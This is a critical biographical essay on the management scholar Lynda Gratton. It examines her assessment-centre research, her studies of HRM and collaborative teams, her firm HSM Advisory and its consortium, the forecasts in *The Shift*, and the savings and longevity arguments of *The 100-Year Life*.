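# Lynda Gratton: from psychologist to scholar of the future of work

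## Training in psychology, British Airways, PA Consulting and London Business School

Lynda Gratton, born in Liverpool in 1955, is a British psychologist and Professor of Management Practice at London Business School. Most readers know her for *The 100-Year Life* (2016), a book she wrote with the economist Andrew Scott about careers when many people will live into their nineties. It has sold more than a million copies, according to London Business School's *Living the 100-year life*. She also founded the research and advisory firm HSM Advisory. Gratton earned a degree and a doctorate in psychology at Liverpool University, then worked at British Airways for about four years. She moved to the management consultancy PA Consulting in 1982 and joined London Business School in 1989.

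### Liverpool and the conveyor belt

Gratton's father managed a factory in the north of England. In a 2024 interview with Thinkers50, a London company that ranks management thinkers, she traced her interest in work to watching him there and to seeing Arthur Miller's play *Death of a Salesman*. At university she planned to become a clinical psychologist. She told Florance (2016) in *‘I still see myself as a psychologist’* that she applied to train in Glasgow but was turned down. Her doctoral research drew her instead to occupational psychology, the study of how people behave and perform at work and how employers select them.

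Gratton's doctorate was on Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs in a work setting. Maslow, an American psychologist, proposed in 1943 that human needs come in a rough order. Food and rest come first, then safety, belonging and esteem, and last self-actualisation, his term for becoming everything one is capable of becoming. A lower need dominates until the person has largely met it, and then the next one becomes the main motive. One testable prediction for the workplace is that people who fear for their jobs should care little about recognition. Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reviewed the research in 1976 and found little support for the strict order, though managers still learn the theory.

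To pay for her doctorate, Gratton worked on a conveyor belt at Terry's chocolate factory in York. She told Thinkers50 that a couple of months on such a line would give anybody a sense of what work is, and that she was fortunate because she could leave, while many of the women beside her could not. She was recalling this some forty-five years later, when she was writing about her own memories of work, and her account may be tidier than the events were.

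Her dates do not quite fit together either. In the same interview, she recalled that she had her PhD in her late twenties, which would mean 1982 or later. But she told Florance that she did her PhD, then spent four years at British Airways, then joined PA in 1982, so she would have started at the airline in about 1978, when she was 23. Perhaps she finished the thesis while already working.

### Chief psychologist or occupational psychologist?

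Accounts of Gratton's role at British Airways differ. Grupo BCC's *Lynda Gratton* and a near-identical page from London Speaker Bureau, both promoting her as a speaker, describe her as an occupational psychologist who worked there for several years. Carter (2012), in *World's Best B-School Professors*, called her the airline's chief psychologist. Gratton used the same title in *My Way*, a 2008 interview in The Independent, where she named chief psychologist as her first job and joked that no later title had matched it.

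Both descriptions can be true, since "occupational psychologist" is a profession and "chief psychologist" is a position. "Chief psychologist" would be a striking title for a first job, but she may have risen to the post during her four years there and shortened the story later. The best evidence for the title is her own account, which no record from the airline confirms. She told Florance that the airline employed many psychologists from the armed forces, and that she learnt a great deal from them about assessment centres and how corporations work.

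### Leaving PA

At PA she learnt to write quickly and for people who were not academics. According to Florance, after three years she became the firm's youngest director and, at that time, its only woman director. The job came with a high salary and a large BMW. In her mid-thirties she saw no women with children at the firm. She told Thinkers50 that she left partly because academic life promised more flexibility, though this was "not by any means the only reason". She told Florance that she had "yearned to get back to academia".

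John Hunt, a professor at London Business School, interviewed Gratton and recruited her. She joined the group that taught organisational behaviour and had to master its curriculum quickly. She became friends with two sociologists there, Rob Goffee and Gareth Jones. In her view, sociology, unlike psychology, extends from the individual to the team and the whole organisation.

Gratton is now Professor of Management Practice, a post the School gives to scholars who connect academic research with the problems managers face. She told Thinkers50 in 2024 that only two people then held it, and described herself as less of a "deep academic" than some of her colleagues. The School still applied its ordinary entry requirement when she sought to join, asking how many journal articles she had published. She had three, all based on her work on assessment centres at British Airways, which she had written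 up on her own initiative.

### Assessment centres and the 1987 paper

An assessment centre is a selection method in which candidates do several exercises that resemble parts of the job, like a group discussion, a role play or an in-tray of letters to deal with. Trained observers rate each candidate in each exercise on set qualities, such as leadership, planning and communication. The employer usually averages the ratings for each quality across the exercises and uses the averages to help decide whom to hire or promote.

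Averaging the ratings across exercises assumes that leadership is a quality a candidate carries from one exercise to the next. If so, a candidate's leadership ratings in the discussion and the role play should agree, or at least agree more closely than ratings of two different qualities in a single exercise.

Ivan Robertson, Gratton and Sharpley tested this in 1987, using data from four centres. Schneider (1990), in *Understanding Assessment Center Dimension and Exercise Constructs*, listed their results alongside those of earlier studies. The figures below are average correlations, where 1 means that two sets of ratings rank and space the candidates identically and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

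| Candidates | Number | Different qualities, same exercise | Same quality, different exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank branch managers | 41 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Undergraduate recruits, oil company | 48 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Undergraduate recruits, food company | 84 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Branch managers, retail chain | 49 | 0.49 | 0.11 |

The assumption fails by a wide margin in all four centres. Robertson and his co-authors also ran a factor analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together, and the groups matched the exercises. They concluded that "exercises (work samples) not dimensions" best describe what underlies the ratings, as quoted by Lance, Lambert and colleagues (2004) in *Revised estimates of dimension and exercise variance components in assessment center*. "Dimensions" is the field's term for the qualities.

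A small example shows what goes wrong. The scores here are invented, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Candidate | Discussion: leadership | Discussion: planning | In-tray: leadership | In-tray: planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Leadership and planning scores correlate at 0.8 within the discussion and 0.9 within the in-tray. Across the two exercises, leadership scores correlate at only 0.3 and planning scores at zero. Candidate B did well in the discussion and badly at the in-tray. The employer's averages give B 2.5 for leadership and 3.5 for planning, which suggests a middling leader who plans rather better. B didn't perform like that in either exercise, and the averages leave out the useful fact that B was good in a group and poor with paperwork.

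Paul Sackett and George Dreher had already published the same pattern from three organisations in 1982, and Schneider treats the 1987 paper as one of several studies that agreed with them. The 1987 paper added four more centres, in different trades and with both managers and new recruits. It also supported the remedy Sackett and Dreher had proposed, which was to treat and score each exercise as a sample of the job.

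Schneider tested whether badly run centres were to blame. Observers with too many qualities to track may form an overall impression and base all their ratings on it. Schneider built a centre to the specialists' recommendations, with better definitions, training and scoring guides, and put 89 high school students through it. The ratings showed no better evidence of stable qualities than before.

A more serious challenge came in 2001, when Filip Lievens and James Conway pooled 34 sets of ratings and found that qualities and exercises each explained 34% of the variation. Both men then joined Lance and colleagues in reanalysing the data. They traced the problem to the statistical model, which assumed that performance in one exercise was unrelated to performance in another. Any relation that did exist was therefore attributed to the qualities. In a model that allowed for such relations, exercises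 explained 52% of the variation on average and a single general quality 14%. Lance and colleagues conceded that nobody can know from real centres' data which model is true.

Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability in assessment centres depends on general and exercise performance*, studied how reliable the scores were for 2,917 candidates for promotion in the UK police. Reliability is the share of the differences between candidates' scores that reflects what the employer meant to measure, rather than error. The average reliability was 0.38 if the employer wants to measure qualities that hold steady across exercises, far below the 0.80 the researchers took as acceptable. It rose to 0.91 if the employer accepts performance in each exercise as worth measuring in its own right. Adding the separate effect of the qualities changed the 0.91 by no more than 0.01.

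In *More than a mirage*, Guenole, Chernyshenko and colleagues (2013) reported contrary evidence from a large assessment centre, where qualities explained more of the variation than exercises did. They argued that much of the older data came from dated designs. This finding looks like an exception. The review *Assessment centers do not measure competencies* calls for employers to stop using the centres to measure such qualities. King's College London's *Helping to make HR evaluations clearer and more meaningful for employees*, based on Jackson's research, gives the milder advice to rate how candidates handle specific tasks.

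The research undermines the explanation of why the centres work, and the practice of telling candidates afterwards that they are weak on one quality or strong on another, but it does not show that the centres fail to pick good people. Schneider cites a 1987 analysis of 107 results in which centre scores correlated at 0.37, after statistical correction, with later measures of success such as job performance and advancement, a respectable figure for a selection method.

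The 1987 paper is probably the one Gratton credits with getting her into academia. She told Thinkers50 that she had kept a large body of assessment centre data from British Airways and written it up with a colleague from Manchester University, producing three articles, one of them "highly cited". The paper's subject fits, and the colleague was very probably Robertson, whose affiliation is given as the Manchester School of Management in *Personnel selection* (Robertson and Smith, 2001). But none of the four centres in the paper belonged to an airline, so its data cannot simply be the set she described, unless she has confused two projects. The other known candidate, *Impact of personnel selection and assessment methods on candidates* (Robertson and Gratton, 1991), came out two years after she joined London Business School, so it could hardly have been on her list of publications when she applied.

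### Soft and hard human resource management

At London Business School, Gratton moved from selecting individuals to the whole of human resource management (HRM), which covers how an organisation recruits, develops, rewards and directs its staff. Her main collaborators in the 1990s were Catherine Truss, Veronica Hope-Hailey, Patrick McGovern and Philip Stiles. In 1997 the five published "Soft and hard models of human resource management: a reappraisal" in the *Journal of Management Studies*.

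Soft HRM seeks results through employees' commitment and development, while hard HRM treats staff as a resource to control and use efficiently, like any other cost. Truss and her four co-authors traced hard HRM to what the American management scholar Douglas McGregor called Theory X in 1960, the view that people dislike work and need supervision. They traced soft HRM to his Theory Y, the view that people will direct themselves towards goals they believe in. Textbooks often combined the two approaches into one model of good practice, but Truss and her co-authors objected that a manager cannot coherently hold both views of the same workforce.

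They then carried out eight in-depth case studies of what organisations did, using questionnaires, interviews and focus groups. The organisations ranged from Hewlett-Packard and Lloyds Bank to a National Health Service hospital trust. The mix of methods mattered because the question was partly about the difference between a policy as a personnel director would describe it and what it was like to work under, which only the employees could describe.

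No organisation practised a pure form of either model. Most used the language of the soft model, but their employees experienced something closer to the hard one, with the organisation's interests coming before the individual's when the two conflicted. For example, a company may present training as a chance for everyone to grow, then pay only for the courses that this year's business plan requires. Its employees get some training, but not the broader opportunity they were promised.

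The eight organisations were willing to let business school researchers in, so they were not a random sample and cannot show how common the gap is across the economy. They were probably firms that took personnel policy seriously, which makes it more telling that the gap appeared there. The paper is more convincing on the gap's existence than on its causes. Some executives may never have meant the soft talk, while others may have meant it but been unable to carry it out. "Human resource management on the line?", a companion article of the same year, bears on the second possibility. It found that line managers, who had to conduct the appraisals and find time for the training, did so unevenly, under pressure from short-term business targets.

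### Living Strategy, executive teaching and Sumantra Ghoshal

The group collected its research in a 1999 book, *Strategic Human Resource Management: Corporate Rhetoric and Human Reality*. A year later Gratton published *Living Strategy*, a book for managers, as sole author. It starts from the idea that people, unlike money and machines, have memories of the past and hopes for the future that affect how they respond to a new policy, and that they look for meaning in what they do. A strategy that ignores this will not be put into practice. The book then takes managers step by step through imagining the future they want, assessing honestly what the organisation can do now, and mapping how pay, training, appraisal and other practices affect one another.

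That last part addresses the 1997 finding most directly. If a company preaches teamwork but pays individual bonuses, employees will judge what it values by the bonuses, and only someone looking at the whole system will notice the contradiction. Gratton told Thinkers50 that she had enjoyed systems thinking from the beginning and had used the same circle of questions many times since: what do we want, where are we now, and how do we get there?

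*Living Strategy* also grew out of an executive programme on human resource strategy that Gratton was already running, and it took up the question she was putting to the executives taking it. London Business School's *Lynda Gratton* calls the programme, "Human Resource Strategy in Transforming Companies", the world's leading one on the subject, though the School is describing its own product. By 2024 she had run it more than fifty times and, by her account, it still had a waiting list, which is firmer evidence of demand. She also teaches degree students an elective on the future of work.

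With Sumantra Ghoshal, a strategy scholar at the School, Gratton turned from the link between a company and its employees to the links among a company's parts. Their article "Integrating the Enterprise" appeared in the *MIT Sloan Management Review* in 2002 and won the journal's prize for the best article on change. Large companies had spent years dividing themselves into business units, each responsible for its own results. This improved performance but gave unit heads little reason to help one another. Ghoshal and Gratton argued that companies could reconnect their units without returning power to headquarters. They distinguished four kinds of integration: operational, through shared technology and standards; intellectual, through shared knowledge; social, through ties among people who hold one another to account; and emotional, through a shared sense of identity and purpose.

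Their fullest example was the oil company BP, and they wrote a teaching case about it that later won its own prize. BP had put the heads of similar business units into peer groups. The members examined one another's plans and targets before top management approved them, and lent one another staff to solve technical problems. The strongest units in a group also took responsibility for helping the weakest improve. Each unit head therefore had to look after the group as well as run a unit. The article explains well how such an arrangement can work, but it relies on selected examples from admired companies, so it cannot show that the arrangement caused their success.

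## Team research, HSM Advisory and the Future of Work Research Consortium

Ghoshal and Gratton had described how the unit heads of one admired company came to help one another. In her next project, Gratton used questionnaires to study what makes people cooperate across several dozen teams. Singapore's Ministry of Manpower paid for part of the work, according to London Business School's *Globalization Technology and Organizational Practice*. A senior fellowship from the Advanced Institute of Management, a publicly funded British research programme, paid for another part.

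### Fifty-five teams in fifteen companies

Gratton ran the study with Tamara Erickson, an American consultant, and the researcher Andreas Voigt. Between 2004 and 2006 they studied 55 teams at 15 large European and American companies. They described the research in *Bridging Faultlines in Diverse Teams*, in MIT Sloan Management Review. The BBC's teams for events such as the 2006 football World Cup could exceed 100 people from more than 15 countries. The researchers sent questionnaires to 2,420 people, and 1,543 replied. They put separate questions to team members, team leaders, personnel heads and the executives who evaluated the teams, so they did not have to rely on the teams' opinions of themselves.

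Gratton and Erickson published the broader results in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007 as "Eight Ways to Build Collaborative Teams". Companies were giving their hardest projects to large teams of specialists who came from different backgrounds and often worked far apart. Each of those features made members less likely to share what they knew or to help one another. Gratton and Erickson looked at more than 100 factors that might offset this, and found eight that were associated with good cooperation.

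Three of the eight concern senior executives, who should spend visibly on relationships, cooperate with one another in public, and coach people informally. Two concern the personnel department, which should teach skills such as resolving conflicts and support a sense of community. The team's leader needs to be good at both tasks and relationships. Teams cooperated well from the start when 20 to 40 per cent of the members already knew one another. They also did better when each person's role was clear but the team had to work out how to reach the goal, which gave members a reason to talk. People with unclear roles waste energy bargaining over who is responsible for what.

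The advice is sensible, but the study supports it less strongly than the article's confident tone implies. If someone tests 100 useless factors at the usual 5% threshold, about five will look significant by chance. Members of a team that works well may also rate their leader and training more favourably, so some of the supposed causes could be effects. The study measured cooperation rather than business success. The article praised the Royal Bank of Scotland's new headquarters for bringing staff together, but the British government had to rescue the bank a year later.

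The article on faultlines looked at why mixed teams split. In 1998, Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan introduced the idea of a faultline, a line along which several differences between team members coincide. In a team of two male engineers in their fifties and two female marketers in their twenties, sex, age and profession all divide the team in the same place. If one man and one woman swapped professions, the team would be just as diverse, but each person would share a profession with someone of the other sex and age group. According to the theory, as summarised in Management Culture's blog post *Leading Diverse Teams* (2012), this is why moderately diverse teams can have more trouble than very uniform or very varied ones.

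Gratton, Voigt and Erickson recommended that leaders concentrate on the task first and turn to relationships later, rather than start with a dinner or an away day, as many would. People who have just met know little about each other beyond age, sex and job, so early socialising can strengthen the subgroups. Working on the task first lets members learn what the others can do.

Other research supports the diagnosis. A 2011 meta-analysis by Sherry Thatcher and Pankaj Patel found more conflict and worse performance in teams with stronger faultlines. *Diversity faultlines, shared objectives, and top management team performance*, a study of 42 top management teams, found that the damage was smaller when members shared objectives. This finding fits the advice to put the task first, but the study doesn't test the article's most distinctive claim, that a leader should switch from tasks to relationships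 partway through.

Later accounts of the project give more teams than the 55 on which the published findings rest. Gratton told Florance in 2016 that she had collected data from 150 teams in Europe and Asia, while London Business School counted more than 200 teams and twenty companies. The School's team figure refers to those that used a computerised diagnostic questionnaire, which the researchers built from their first results. The five extra companies in its count may have sent executives to the project's workshops without putting forward a team. The 150 may be the teams that Singapore's money paid for, or just a rough recollection.

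### Hot Spots, Glow and the Lehman Brothers Centre

Gratton turned the research into a book for managers, *Hot Spots* (2007). A Hot Spot is her name for a place in an organisation where cooperation produces unusual energy and innovation. She put the recipe as a formula:

Hot Spot = (cooperative mindset × boundary spanning × igniting purpose) × productive capacity

A cooperative mindset is the expectation that people will help one another. Boundary spanning means having ties beyond one's own group, and an igniting purpose is a question, task or vision that people want to work on. Productive capacity covers the habits that turn this energy into results, such as keeping commitments and resolving conflicts.

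Because the formula multiplies its elements, one low score can outweigh two high ones. Suppose, with invented scores from 0 to 1 and productive capacity held equal, that one team scores 0.9 on mindset and boundary spanning but 0.1 on purpose. Its product is 0.08, while a team with 0.5 on all three reaches 0.13. Researchers could test the formula against a simple sum of the scores, but Gratton used it to organise her advice and did not fit it to data. A-Speakers, a bureau that promotes her talks, quotes her as saying that Singapore's grant enabled her to "fully understand cooperation", but no survey of teams could achieve that.

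Gratton told Thinkers50 that when a topic interests her, she tends to write one book for managers and another for individuals. *Glow* (2009) is the version of *Hot Spots* for individuals, and covers how to become cooperative, build wide networks and find work that excites other people. She added that it is "not a book I love".

Over the same years Gratton was executive director of the Lehman Brothers Centre for Women in Business, which the School's dean, Laura Tyson, founded in 2006. The investment bank had reportedly committed £1.75 million over five years. The Centre's *Innovative Potential: Men and Women in Teams* (2007) drew on about 100 teams and found that those with an even balance of men and women generally had the best conditions for innovation, such as readiness to experiment and to speak up without fear. It measured those conditions through questionnaires, so it does not show that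 balanced teams innovate more. Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and the Centre later dropped the bank's name.

### From the Hot Spots Movement to HSM Advisory

*Hot Spots* also gave its name to a business. HSM Advisory dates its founding to 2008, while other accounts give 2005 or 2006. The legal company began in March 2000 as Living Strategy Limited, according to *Company Overview for HSM ADVISORY LTD (03955298)* from Companies House, the official UK register. It shared that name with the book Gratton published that year. It became Hot Spots Movement Limited in September 2007 and HSM Advisory in July 2021. Gratton told Thinkers50 that a brand expert had objected to the old name.

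Most likely, she had a company for her consulting work from 2000 and built it into a research and advisory firm with its own staff in about 2008. The dates of 2005 and 2006 fall within the period of the team study, and the register records no change of name in either year.

The firm sells research and advice, mostly to the heads of personnel at large companies. By the time of the School's account, its clients included American Express, Cisco, John Lewis, Microsoft and Vodafone. Besides consulting, it has offered talks, online discussions among a client's staff, and an "Organisational Index", which plots 14 indicators to track vague qualities such as culture over time.

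In 2026 HSM Advisory was promoting "BetterWork", its term for work in which business results and employees' enthusiasm strengthen each other. *The BetterWork©Community* describes an annual subscription that includes three research papers a year, a chatbot that draws on the firm's library, and tickets to a June conference with Gratton. Companies can buy a larger package that adds a one-hour advisory call each quarter. The firm was inviting people to join in March 2026, but by August it had marked the scheme "Coming Soon", perhaps because it had postponed the launch.

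HSM Advisory is a small business, with 19 employees and net assets of £1.15 million in March 2024, according to Endole's *HSM Advisory Ltd*, a digest of company filings. The filings also record that Gratton ceased to be a "person with significant control", usually someone with more than a quarter of the shares or votes, in January 2024. Her directorship ended on 29 July 2025. In March 2026 the firm's profile of her still called her its chief executive. The profile may have been out of date, since she had told Thinkers50 in 2024 that other people ran the firm, though a chief executive need not sit on the board. She founded the firm and was still the main attraction at its conference.

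### How the consortium works

The firm's longest-running product is the Future of Work Research Consortium, a group of companies whose executives take part in research on how work is changing. Gratton had assembled such groups before, including one for *Living Strategy*. She told Florance that this one began in 2009, and in 2024 she told Thinkers50 that it was in its fifteenth year, which fits. The School gives 2011, and some sources give 2008. The School's date seems too late, because *The Shift*, published in 2011, grew out of the consortium's research. The 2008 date may come from confusing the consortium's founding with the firm's.

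Companies join by invitation and pay for a year's programme. As the School described it, each company sends a team of at least five executives to workshops, where they discuss that year's questions with Gratton, her researchers and their counterparts from other members. Between meetings the discussion continues on an online platform, FoWlab, which hosts "jams", two-day brainstorming sessions in which large numbers of employees respond to one another while facilitators keep the conversation going. Unlike a survey, a jam can raise questions that nobody thought of beforehand. Afterwards the organisers analyse the conversation for its main themes. Members also had a library of research and a weekly newsletter, the *FoWville Gazette*.

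Gratton and her colleagues then turn the material into articles, books and reports for members. In "The Third Wave of Virtual Work" (2013), Gratton and Tammy Johns argued that companies had learnt first to use freelancers and then to let employees work remotely, and were now starting to bring remote workers back together in shared spaces. *The Key* (2014) argues that large companies have the skills and reach to help with problems like youth unemployment and climate change, and that doing so makes them more resilient.

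More than 60 organisations had taken part when the School published its account. The consortium later took the name Future of Work by HSM. HSM Advisory's *Pioneers in The Future of Work* describes it as having an annual retainer, three studies a year and more than 30 multinational members. HSM Advisory's *Dr Anna Gurun*, a profile of the programme's director, gives a total of more than 100 organisations over 15 years. The firm's subscription advertising gives a figure of 200, which probably includes other clients.

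Much of this detail comes from a document the School wrote to promote its own research. The UK government distributes research money to universities partly on the results of a periodic assessment. In 2014 the assessors marked effects outside academia for the first time, and these marks made up a fifth of the total. Each institution wrote up its best examples as "impact case studies", and the School submitted one on Gratton. It lists clients, prizes, newsletter readers and officials whom the assessors could contact, but contains no measurement of whether any team or company performed better after using her work.

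The arrangement has an obvious weakness because the consortium studies the same organisations that pay for it and vouch for its value. Singapore's Ministry of Manpower helped fund the team research, used the resulting diagnostic, joined the consortium and made Gratton a fellow. The School then offered the ministry's former head as a referee. Shell and Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, were founding members, and the School offered their executives as referees too. None of this is improper or secret, but a researcher who needs members to renew each year has little reason to publish that a member's favourite policy failed, and members who have paid and taken part have reason to believe it was worthwhile.

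The School presents the overlap as a strength, saying that those who benefit from the research were "integral to the research programme". This view has some merit, because few researchers could study 55 large corporate teams without the companies' help, and executives who have helped to frame a question are more likely to act on the answer. The joint work is well suited to finding out what large employers are worried about and what they are trying, but much less suited to finding out which of their experiments work, because that requires a comparison with companies that did something else and a willingness to report disappointing results.

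### *The Shift* and its forecasts for 2025

The consortium's best-known product is *The Shift* (2011), in which Gratton and her corporate partners imagined working life in 2025. They considered five forces together: technology, globalisation, longer lives, changes in society such as more varied families, and energy. They used these forces to write stories about a day in the life of fictional people, some living in a "default future", where individuals and companies drift, and others in a "crafted future", where they have made deliberate choices.

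Jill, a Londoner in the default future, checks her messages constantly and has virtual meetings with Beijing in the morning and Los Angeles in the afternoon, which leaves her no time to observe, learn or play. Miguel, in the crafted future, lives in Brazil and designs urban transport online with planners in the Indian city of Lucknow. The technology is much the same in both stories. In the book, Gratton advises readers to move from Jill's life to Miguel's by mastering a series of specialisms, building varied networks and valuing satisfying experiences above consumption.

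Gratton assessed the book's predictions herself in early 2024, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Predictions for the Workplace of 2025, Revisited*. She was franker than most forecasters, giving as much space to her errors as to her successes. The table lists her verdicts and whether each forecast was precise enough to be proven wrong, which she did not assess.

| Forecast for 2025 | Gratton's verdict | Could it have failed? | Outcome |
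|---|---|---|---|
| Work becomes fragmented and isolating | Right | Hardly, as it had no measure or amount | True of many people, but hard to compare with 2010 |
| People want more flexibility and autonomy | Right | Hardly, as it gave only a direction | Hybrid work spread widely after 2020 |
| Skilled people work worldwide through online platforms | Partly right | Partly | Some do well, but many platform workers are poorly paid |
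| Avatars and hologram calls are in regular use | Wrong | Yes | Rare at work |
| Globalisation continues | Wrong | Partly | World trade roughly flat as a share of output since 2008 |
| Five billion people are online | None given | Yes | About 5.5 billion by 2024 |
| A shortage of oil raises energy prices | None given | Yes | Brent crude averaged about $69 a barrel in 2025, against $80 in 2010 |

Most of the forecasts she marked as right were very unlikely to be wrong. Of the three forecasts that could clearly have failed, two did, and the one that came true was a projection already in circulation when she wrote. In her column she mentioned the oil shortage as an example of the project's breadth, but did not say that it had not happened. Later in 2024 she told Thinkers50 that she had got all of the dark side right and less of the bright side, and that she "had to slightly fudge it a bit",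 apparently referring to the scoring.

Some of the successes also described things that already existed. Miguel uses a platform with 200,000 registered problem solvers, about as many as InnoCentive, an American company that posts scientific problems online, had in 2010. Gratton called the fragmented future a "three-minute world", but Gloria Mark and Víctor González had found in 2004 that office workers spent about three minutes on a task before switching. Gratton had already argued for giving employees more choice in her 2004 book, *The Democratic Enterprise*. She more or less admits this overlap with the present in the subtitle of *The Shift*, *The Future of Work Is Already Here*. Spotting early which habits of a minority will spread takes real skill, but it is different from foreseeing something new.

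She also listed what the book missed. It included cognitive assistants, but she underestimated how quickly individuals would take up generative AI. She did not expect the rise of nationalism, and thought historians and political commentators would have warned her. The book left out the pandemic, which she attributed to not consulting health specialists. That omission is more surprising than she acknowledged, because the World Health Organization declared a swine flu pandemic in June 2009, the year her project began.

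Gratton was too hard on herself for believing technologists' predictions about autonomous cars and robots, which were closer to the truth than she thought. She told Thinkers50 in 2024 that technologists had led her to expect both in the street by then, and that "we don't have any of those things". But Waymo, Google's sister company, had been selling driverless rides to the public in Phoenix since 2020, and Starship's delivery robots had been using the pavements of Milton Keynes, about fifty miles from London, since 2018. By early 2026 Waymo provided more than 400,000 rides a week in several American cities and Baidu ran a large driverless service in China, though driverless cars were still uncommon in most of the world.

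It may be unfair to judge *The Shift* by its predictions. Raconteur, a business publication, noted at the end of 2024 that parts of both futures had come true, which was always likely when one was bleak and the other hopeful. Gratton argues in its defence that imagining a day in 2025 prepared leaders to revise their assumptions when the world changed. The move to home working in 2020 would have been a good test of this claim, but nobody seems to have compared how consortium members and similar companies outside it coped.

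## Writing on longer lives, hybrid work and AI since 2016

Longer lives were one of the five forces in *The Shift*. Gratton raised the subject with her colleague Andrew Scott, and they spent about a year discussing what would happen if everyone lived to 100. In *The 100-Year Life*, Gratton and Scott (2016) argue that many children now born in rich countries will live to about 100, and that few people can save enough in a career of ordinary length to pay for such a long retirement. They therefore expect people to work into their seventies or eighties. Because the three-stage life of education, work and retirement will not suit such long lives, they expect a multi-stage life to replace it, with several periods of work, learning and rest in varying order. To live it well, people will need intangible assets, such as skills, health, friendships and the ability to change, as well as money.

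### How long will today's children live?

A child born in the West has a better than even chance of living to 105, according to figures from the book reported in City A.M.'s *Investing beyond 100* in July 2016. The forecast extends a trend in which life expectancy in the world's longest-lived country has risen by about three months every year since 1840.

The forecast also depends on how life expectancy is measured. Period life expectancy, the figure most often in the news, assumes that a child who is eight today will face the same risk of dying at 55 as a 55-year-old does now. Cohort life expectancy is higher because it allows for medical progress over the 47 years in between. Gratton and Scott used cohort estimates, which are better for planning a life but require a forecast of that progress. They expected the gains to slow only when life expectancy reached 110 or 120.

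Gains in life expectancy have already slowed. Gavin Ralston, in *Book review*, written for the asset manager Schroders, noted that American life expectancy did not rise in 2015, when it stood at 78.8 years. In 2024 it was 79.0, whereas the old trend would have added more than two years. The United States does worse than most rich countries, but gains have slowed elsewhere too. In 2024 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues published a study of death rates between 1990 and 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. They concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 unless medicine can slow ageing itself.

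Olshansky and colleagues worked from period death rates, so Gratton and Scott could reply that the study leaves out future progress. A 2025 study by José Andrade and colleagues is harder to answer because they forecast cohort life expectancy, which allows for such progress. They looked at 23 rich countries and expected no generation born between 1939 and 2000 to live to 100 on average. Much of the earlier gain came from saving young children, and so few now die in rich countries that preventing more of these deaths would add little. Jane, the fictional character who represents the young in *The 100-Year Life*, was born in 1998 and lives to 100, which now looks unusually long for her generation.

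*The Hundred Year Life Report*, by Gratton's firm HSM Advisory, goes further than the book and claims that anyone who lives healthily to 60 today will "most likely survive" to 100. In official British estimates quoted by City A.M., men then aged 30 to 60 had an 18% chance of reaching even 90, and women of the same age had a 29% chance.

### What a long retirement costs

The book works out the savings problem through three characters. Each wants a pension worth half of his or her final salary.

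| Character | Born | Lives to | Saving rate, ordinary career | Saving rate, longer career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 1945 | 70 | 4.3% of income | Not needed |
| Jimmy | 1971 | 85 | 17.2%, retiring at 65 | 8%, retiring at 77 |
| Jane | 1998 | 100 | 25%, retiring at 65 | 11%, retiring at 85 |

The rates for longer careers come from Dodwell's newspaper column, *‘Juvenescence’ and why we need to act younger to thrive*. Jack's rate comes from *The 100-Year Life*, Callihan's (2019) summary of the book. Jack also had a state pension and a company pension, so the jump from his rate to Jimmy's reflects worse pensions as well as longer life.

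Jimmy's figure is easy to reproduce approximately. The book assumes that savings earn 3% a year above inflation. He needs half a salary for each of the 20 years from 65 to 85, and since the money left in the fund keeps earning, he needs less than ten salaries to start with:

Fund needed at 65 = 0.5 × (1 − 1.03⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.03 = 7.4 final salaries

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that he starts work at 21, that his pay also grows by 3% a year above inflation, and that he gets no state pension. Money he saves at 30 then grows exactly as fast as his salary, so each year's saving ends up worth the same share of his final pay. He has 44 years in which to build the fund:

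Saving rate = 7.4 ÷ 44 = 17%

Working longer helps him because he saves for more years and has fewer years of retirement to pay for. If he retires at 77, the same method gives about 6%, a little below the book's 8%.

Few people save close to 17%. According to City A.M., Britons aged 50 to 55 saved more than any other age group between 2000 and 2005, at 5.5% of their income. Ralston still called the book's view too bleak. He recommended contributions of 15%, a modest rise in the retirement age and some form of automatic or compulsory saving, and cited Australia, whose compulsory scheme was moving towards 12%. His employer sells pension investments, but he has a point. His rate is only about two percentage points below the book's figure for Jimmy, and he disagrees with the book much more about whether a government can get people to save that much. A full British state pension is also worth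 roughly a third of median full-time pay, so someone on that pay has much less than half a salary left to fund.

A milder version of the savings argument also holds for a shorter life. If Jane lives to 90, the simple method requires her to save 20% to retire at 65, or 11% to retire at 75. She still has to work longer than her grandparents did, but perhaps ten years less than the book expects. In a Boston College blog post, *The 100-Year Life: Is It Real?*, Margolis likewise concludes that even a life of 80 to 90 years needs rethinking.

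HSM Advisory is also less careful here. In its report, Jane saves 43% for her 35-year retirement. If her salary stayed flat and her savings earned nothing, she would need to save only about 40%.

### Who can live a multi-stage life?

Gratton and Scott divide intangible assets into three kinds. Productive assets, such as skills and professional contacts, help people succeed at work. Vitality assets are physical and mental health and close relationships. Transformational assets, which help people change direction, are self-knowledge, openness to new experience and a varied network. All three kinds deteriorate without upkeep. Skills learnt at 20 will not last until 80, and a person who works without pause for 60 years is likely to damage their health and friendships.

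The book therefore describes new stages that people can enter at almost any age. An explorer travels or tries things out to learn what suits her. An independent producer builds something of her own and gains a reputation through it, and someone in the portfolio stage combines paid work, voluntary work and time for friends. People will spend some of their leisure on learning and renewal, which the book calls "re-creation". Couples will have to take turns, with one earning while the other retrains.

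All this assumes a good deal of freedom. Steve Webb, a former British pensions minister, told City A.M. that the idea was "a bit naïve, a bit idealistic". Most people cannot take two years off at 43, he said, and those who do will lose some of their best-paid years and probably harm their careers. Ralston added that people need to be confident a break will raise their lifetime earnings, which it is unlikely to do for most. Gratton told Thinkers50 that Scott had warned her that switching from one kind of work to another is very costly. She thinks she avoided the cost because she has been a professor, chief executive, speaker and adviser, but always on the subject of work. Her career is therefore poor evidence of whether people can move between unrelated occupations, such as from machinist to nurse.

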